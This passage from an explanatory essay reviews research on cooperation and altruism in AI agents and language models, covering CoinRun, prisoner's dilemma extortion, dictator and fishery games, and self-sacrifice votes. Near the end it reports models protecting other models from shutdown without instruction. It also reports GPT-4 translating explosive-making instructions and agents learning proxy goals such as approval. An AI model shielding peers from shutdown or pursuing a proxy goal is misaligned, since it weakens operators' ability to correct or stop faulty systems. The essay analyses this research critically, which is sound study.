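| It has a fixed habit of helping | Helps | Helps |

Motives can also be mixed. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, but none of these reasons would be enough on its own. She might stop giving if she lost the deduction, even though she cares about the people she helps.

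The test can show that a program learned something other than what its developers wanted. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end, so it wasn't going there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did not run to the end.

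Language models are harder to test, because changing the outcome usually means changing the prompt. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably caused the refusal by drawing attention to the danger. Taken literally, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make the explosive.

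### Cooperation through mutual pressure

Self-interested agents can learn to cooperate as a by-product of learning to work out how others behave. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each network learned only from its own rewards. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed players, which had random probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible result of the previous round. The agents had to infer from the moves whom they were playing.

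The learning agents came to cooperate, but they ended up in mutual defection if the researchers told them whom they were playing or if they trained only against each other. Weis and colleagues then reproduced the process in stages.

At first, an agent trained against fixed players only. It learned to recognise each player's strategy during a game and adapt to it. Adapting made the agent easy to exploit, and a new agent that trained against a frozen copy learned to extort it.

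An extorter makes cooperation the victim's best option but leaves the victim only a small share of the benefit. Suppose the payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner. An extorter might cooperate 60% of the time after the victim cooperates and never after the victim defects. A victim that always cooperates then averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round, compared with about 1 if it always defects. The extorter averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 against a victim that always cooperates.

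Finally, the researchers let two extorters train against each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate, and both could adapt, so they cooperated more as each game went on. Further training reinforced this behaviour. In the full experiment, the fixed players kept the agents adaptable and therefore open to pressure from each other.

Nobody rewarded the agents for helping, so their cooperation is a by-product of reasoning about how to act. It is still strategic, because an agent that adapts perfectly would defect against a partner that was certain to cooperate regardless.

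The varied partners probably also make it less likely that concern for others will arise by accident. The first CoinRun program could confuse the coin with the end of the level because the two always went together. Similarly, an agent whose partner always succeeded when it did might learn to pursue its partner's success. But the fixed players include some that an agent can gain by exploiting, so it learns in training to distinguish its own success from its partner's.

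### Agents that predict themselves

Agents might also cooperate without putting pressure on each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised agent that treats itself as part of the world it tries to predict. It considers many possible "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour and everything around it.

An embedded agent learns about the world from its own actions as well as from what it observes, while a conventional agent learns only from what it observes. If an embedded agent cooperates, it gives more weight to universes in which similar agents cooperate, and so expects more cooperation from them. It chooses its actions by evidential decision theory, which Bostrom mentioned as a possible reason to care about similar agents.

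Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs above, and expects the other player to make the same choice as it does with probability q. If it cooperates, it expects 3q. If it defects, it expects

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q.

It therefore cooperates when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7 (about 71%). Against an exact copy q is 1, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. An agent that considers only what its choice causes would defect even against a copy, because it can't change the copy's choice.

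The agent doesn't have to be told that others resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues give simpler universes a higher starting probability, and a universe with two similar agents is simpler than one with two unrelated agents because one description can cover much of both. They prove that their agents settle into behaviour that is the best response to their own beliefs, provided those beliefs give some probability to the world they are in. The proof applies to ideal agents, and no experiment shows that language models reason this way.

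Such cooperation would suit a loosely coupled network because it needs no messages, so delays wouldn't interrupt it. It also seems to meet the condition about repayment, since the players meet only once. But Meulemans and colleagues say the agent cooperates because it can expect a higher reward for itself. If the copy were certain to cooperate, the agent would do better to defect and get 5. It also has no such reason to help agents very different from itself, which might include most people.

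### Sharing games

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money with another. The other player can't refuse or retaliate, so researchers often treat sharing as a measure of altruism. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes another explanation, that people follow a norm of equal division and feel uncomfortable when they break it.

In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) describe how, in December 2022, they had four early OpenAI models play for tokens that paid for the use of the models. In the first test, where nobody else was affected, the most capable model, text-davinci-003, took as many tokens as possible 92% of the time, while the others did so less than 20% of the time. When it could share, text-davinci-003 gave a median of 32–36% to other AI models, 22% to the human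 experimenter and 24% to a charity.

This generosity was probably not a sacrifice, because a model gains nothing obvious when someone pays to use it. The preference for other AI models may also come from the wording of the prompt, which said that the experimenter would use an AI recipient's tokens with that model but that a human recipient would get money.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. Changing one word in the prompt to make it a selfish decision-maker instead of a generous one reduced its gifts from 49.1% to 22.1%.

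The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts. They then ran the generous prompt but set some of these features to the values they had under the selfish one. Changing the features most active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of features from a comparison group.

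The features also affected other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it. Llama normally sent 16.4% of its money. Shifting its internal activity in the generous direction raised this to 43.2%, and shifting it in the selfish direction lowered it to 2.8%. The same shifts hardly affected its answers to reasoning puzzles.

The model's generosity is therefore more than a memorised answer to one game. But the features could just as easily represent a fairness norm, or the kind of character the model is playing, as a desire for the other player to do well. Zhang and colleagues warn that generous behaviour alone doesn't show what produces it.

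### How much is imitation?

Language models learn from text in which people share, praise sharing and describe the games used to study it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models which reason before answering gave more in the dictator game when researchers induced sadness, as people do. That looks like imitation, though a model could imitate people's reasoning as well as their choices.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested how closely language models behave like people. Twelve models, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, played several well-known games. In the public goods game, players contribute to a shared pool that benefits everyone, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. People typically start by contributing about half their money and then contribute less. Eight of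 eleven models started close to the human level, but none finished close to it. Seven contributed more over time, three didn't change and only one contributed less.

He also changed the payoffs so that the usual human response was no longer profitable. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, which the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but people tend to reject very low offers. In his version, a player who rejected an offer got 40 points, so a self-interested player should reject any offer below 40.

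Only the model trained for reasoning had a cutoff of 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is closer to people's usual cutoff in the original game. Qwen3-8B accepted all 540 offers across both versions of the game, even 10 points when it could have had 40. It probably wasn't responding to the payoffs at all, so that choice doesn't show that it gave up 30 points to let the other player keep 90.

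Imitation explains some of the generosity, especially at the start of a game, but much of the models' behaviour matches neither human habits nor self-interest. Small changes in presentation can also affect behaviour more than either one. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points, though the order should make no difference to an agent that cares about its partner.

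### Sharing a lake

In GovSim, a group of language-model agents shares a resource over time, such as a fishery, which collapses if they take too much. Most groups fail to preserve it. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), this is mostly because the agents don't work out the long-term effects of what they take, so the failures aren't good evidence of selfishness. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't treat cooperation as a stable property of a model, since it also depends on the setting.

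*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) made the choice much harsher. Five agents fish in one lake, and each needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that falls short and has no savings leaves the game permanently. In the abundant version, the lake can supply 50 units per round, well above the 35 the group needs. In the fatal scarcity version, it can supply only 28, enough for four agents. The agents can write laws as short programs and vote on them, including laws that remove a member.

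In a separate test, Rehm held one such law fixed and varied the situation and the wording of the prompt. Across eight models, agents voted for their own removal 4% of the time when supplies were abundant, 8% when they were just sufficient and 34% when scarcity was fatal. Of these experiments, this one perhaps comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The agent gives up its place, the prompt doesn't ask it to, and it can't get anything in return once it has left. The results also fit the test of intention, because agents rarely volunteered when the others could survive anyway.

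The sacrifice may have less generous explanations. Under fatal scarcity, an agent may expect to starve even if it stays, in which case it gives up less by leaving. The sacrifice also exists only within the game, where the model may be playing a character who would act nobly.

The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than scarcity. One sentence about duty to the community raised the agents' acceptance of their own removal to 91% under fatal scarcity, and one telling them to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Rehm concludes that the models have almost no stable disposition towards sacrifice.

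Concern for other agents was no steadier. Telling voters that the removed agent would die reduced support for removing a peer by 10 percentage points, but telling them that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning reduced it by 28 points. In another test, a removal law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Many who voted for the delayed removal had described it in their own words, so they hadn't overlooked it.

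However, when Rehm gave the group a reserve of 100 units, the agents almost stopped proposing removals and shared out the reserve instead. An agent that wanted everyone to survive would do this, but so would one that only wanted to avoid being removed.

More reasoning had mixed effects. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. In Rehm's fishery under fatal scarcity, reasoning raised the share of groups that reached the end without anyone starving from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all of these successes involved removing members. Reasoning seems to have made the agents better at keeping the group going, but not necessarily kinder to each member.

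Behaviour also depends on the choice of model. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) distinguishes "Adaptive Egoists", which start out self-interested but become more helpful as the group develops norms, from "Utilitarian Optimizers", which try to maximise total benefit from the start. The egoists resemble people who come to follow their community's rules, as in Sripada's proposal. To find out whether the egoists had acquired a new end, researchers would have to move them to a group without those norms and see whether they kept helping.

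### Favouring other AI systems

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that AI models protected other models from shutdown without being told to. This is the clearest case of language models favouring others against their instructions. But Rehm points out that protecting the other models had no material downside for the protector, so it doesn't meet the condition of sacrifice. The models might also have been continuing a familiar story about loyalty between machines.

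If AI models really did care about each other, the motive would be unselfish, but it might leave people worse off. An operator may want to shut down a model because it is faulty or dangerous, and a second model that cares about the first would have a reason to interfere. Agents that care about each other could therefore be harder to supervise, even though their concern also makes them easier to coordinate.

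### Agents built to help

Developers can also deliberately build in concern for others. Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded an agent for increasing the choices open to another, measured by how many situations the other could reach. Such an agent doesn't need to learn its partner's goal. It might open a door, for example, without knowing where the partner wants to go. But having more choices isn't always better. A parent who puts a gate at the top of the stairs helps a toddler by reducing the toddler's choices.

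Self-other overlap training changes a model's internal activity so that it processes information about others more like information about itself. Developers hope this will make the model deceive others less. Proposals for intrinsic kindness go further and would make the good of others one of the system's motivations from the start.

If any of these methods produces real concern for others, it won't show that such concern arises by itself, because someone will have designed it. Design does let developers choose whom the agent should care about, including people, but they would still have to check what it had learned. If helping people always earned their approval during training, the agent might have learned to seek approval rather than to help, much as the first CoinRun program learned the wrong goal.
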